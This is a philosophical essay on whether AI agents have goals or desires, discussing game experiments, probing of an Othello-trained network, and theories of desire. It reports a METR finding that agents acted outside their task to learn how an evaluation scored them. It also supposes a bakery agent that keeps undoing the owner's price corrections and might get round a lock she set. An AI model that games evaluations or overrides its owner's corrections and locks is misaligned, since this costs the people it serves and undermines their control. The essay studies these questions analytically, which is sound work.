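Games test what a model does as well as what it says it prefers. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) in which two versions of ChatGPT played both roles. After playing as the responder, the older version tended to offer more as the proposer, while the newer version's offers didn't change. But after playing as the proposer, the newer version tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder.

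Goldstein and Levinstein think this behaviour suggests that the models can plan, though they don't regard it as decisive. The experiment does show that the models have a disposition that varies with experience, but it is unclear what goal, if any, that disposition serves. A player who only wanted money would have no reason to accept less after changing roles, unless the earlier round had taught it something about its opponent.

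An agent's response to obstacles is a better test. Suppose the company that hosts the bakery's website changes the login page. A fixed routine would keep trying the old page, whereas an agent with a more general disposition would look for the new one, correct the prices and then stop. This would meet Barandiaran and Rama's conditions for goal-directed behaviour. The agents that revise their code when a test fails already behave somewhat like this. They have a disposition to pursue a goal, at least for the length of a job.

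Sometimes the agent also represents the goal, in a plan it has written. The plan then works like the shopping list in Anscombe's example. If the plan is for the program to sort names alphabetically and the program doesn't, the agent changes the program and not the plan.

Frankish compares the machinery of such explicit reasoning to "a penthouse without the lower floors". People can commit themselves to treating an outcome as a goal and then reason consciously about how to reach it. But they choose their goals in light of their needs, and they rely on simpler abilities that they share with other animals. A language model can write down the same kind of commitment without those needs or abilities. This explains why the agent's plan doesn't reveal a deeper want, though the plan can still direct what the agent does.

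### Looking for goals inside the network

Most agents don't write down everything that guides them, so researchers also look inside the network. They have had more success finding representations of the world than of goals. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained *probes*, separate programs designed to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

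Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's activity so that it represented a square differently, and its predicted next move changed to fit the altered board. So the network represents the board and uses that representation. Later research suggests that it does this through many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method.

None of this shows that the network wants to win. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that it plays out possible future moves to find a way to win. It learned to continue lists of moves, whichever side was winning, and it usually picks legal moves. The experiments show that it represents a world but not that it represents a goal, so it is a small working example of a modeller with no evident wants.

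Similar experiments could be used to look for goals. Millière and Buckner describe two tests for a representation, such as one of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. First, a probe must be able to read this information from the network's activity. Second, removing the information must affect what the network does, for example by making its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. To find a goal in the bakery's agent, experimenters would need a state they could change so that the agent worked towards different prices while its predictions about the website stayed the same.

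The second test is essential because language models probably represent many goals that aren't theirs. The people who wrote the training text had goals, and knowing a writer's goals makes it easier to predict what she will write next. A probe might therefore find the thought "the prices should match" in the network, but this could be a representation of what the baker wants. Byrnes similarly distinguishes a person's value function from her idea of it, and only the value function evaluates her plans.

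Probes can also detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a network represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements, so they had probably learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth. A probe for goals might likewise learn to detect any mention of success.

Even a good probe might find nothing in an agent that has a goal. Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker could follow a rule of grammar through shortcuts that earlier correction had made consistent with it, so nobody would find her brain using the rule as she spoke. An agent could similarly pursue a goal through many learned habits. It would then be disposed to pursue the goal without representing it, and engineers would have no single state to edit to change its goal.

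### What it means to ascribe a motive

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that a group of agents that had acted outside their task seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation scored them. To ascribe this motive is at least to claim that one hypothesis predicts the agents' behaviour better than others do. An agent that wants to understand the scoring should keep investigating after it finds the correct answers and stop once it understands the scoring, whereas an agent that wants the answers should do the reverse. Investigators could test this by running the agents again with either the answers or an explanation of the scoring freely available.

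A stronger claim would be that each agent internally represented the scoring system as something to find out about, and that this representation guided what it did. This claim needs evidence from inside the network. The agents' written reasoning would help, but Cappelen and Dever accept that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. Whether the agents felt curious or needed to know is a separate question, since they could have behaved the same way without any such feeling or need.

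A motive also has to be ascribed to the right thing. If agents look for the scoring system only in one test, with certain tools and instructions, then the motive belongs to those agents and not to the network they run on. If the same network looks for the scoring system in many unrelated tasks, its training is a more likely source, and changing the instructions may not be enough to stop the behavior.

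### Goals without needs

Whether the bakery's agent wants the prices to match depends on the account of desire. If desires are dispositions, it does, provided that it would use whatever means it believed would work. On Millikan's account, it needs a state whose function is to guide it towards matching prices, and the plan it writes for itself is a good candidate. On Schroeder's account, it probably wants nothing, because reward no longer changes the network's connections after training. On the evaluative account, matching prices would have to seem good to the agent, and it could report that they are good even if they didn't seem so to it.

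Theories that tie wanting to bodies or living things give less support to the idea that language models want anything. According to the thermodynamic account, today's software agents have no real desires. Under desire homuncularism, the agent would need to have parts that care about something. Hunter's account could allow that an overheating server wants cooling, as a rusting gear wants oil, but this want would be unrelated to the agent's work on the prices.

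The agent could cause the baker trouble under any of these theories. Suppose she mistypes the price of a £40 cake as £4 in the spreadsheet. She corrects it on the website, but each time the agent changes it back within an hour, because it is keeping the website in line with the spreadsheet. A more capable agent might also find a way round a lock she put on the page. Its persistence could cost her money even if it needed nothing and didn't mind whether it succeeded.

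Whether anyone can harm the agent is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that someone is harmed when her desires are frustrated, but add that harm may also require something more, such as consciousness. Cappelen and Dever think that having goals is enough to make a model's "life" go better or worse. If they are right, the baker slightly harms the agent by switching it off while it is pursuing a goal. If welfare also requires needs or feelings, she may not harm it at all.

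An agent without needs may even be harder to control. Frankish suggests that if engineers built social robots with needs of their own, we could manage them by appealing to their interests and social attitudes, and could teach them to control themselves. Language models have no interests, so he thinks we will probably have to control the people who build and use them instead. The baker, for example, can't influence her agent by promising it a day off or threatening to dismiss it, so she has to correct the spreadsheet or take away the agent's password.
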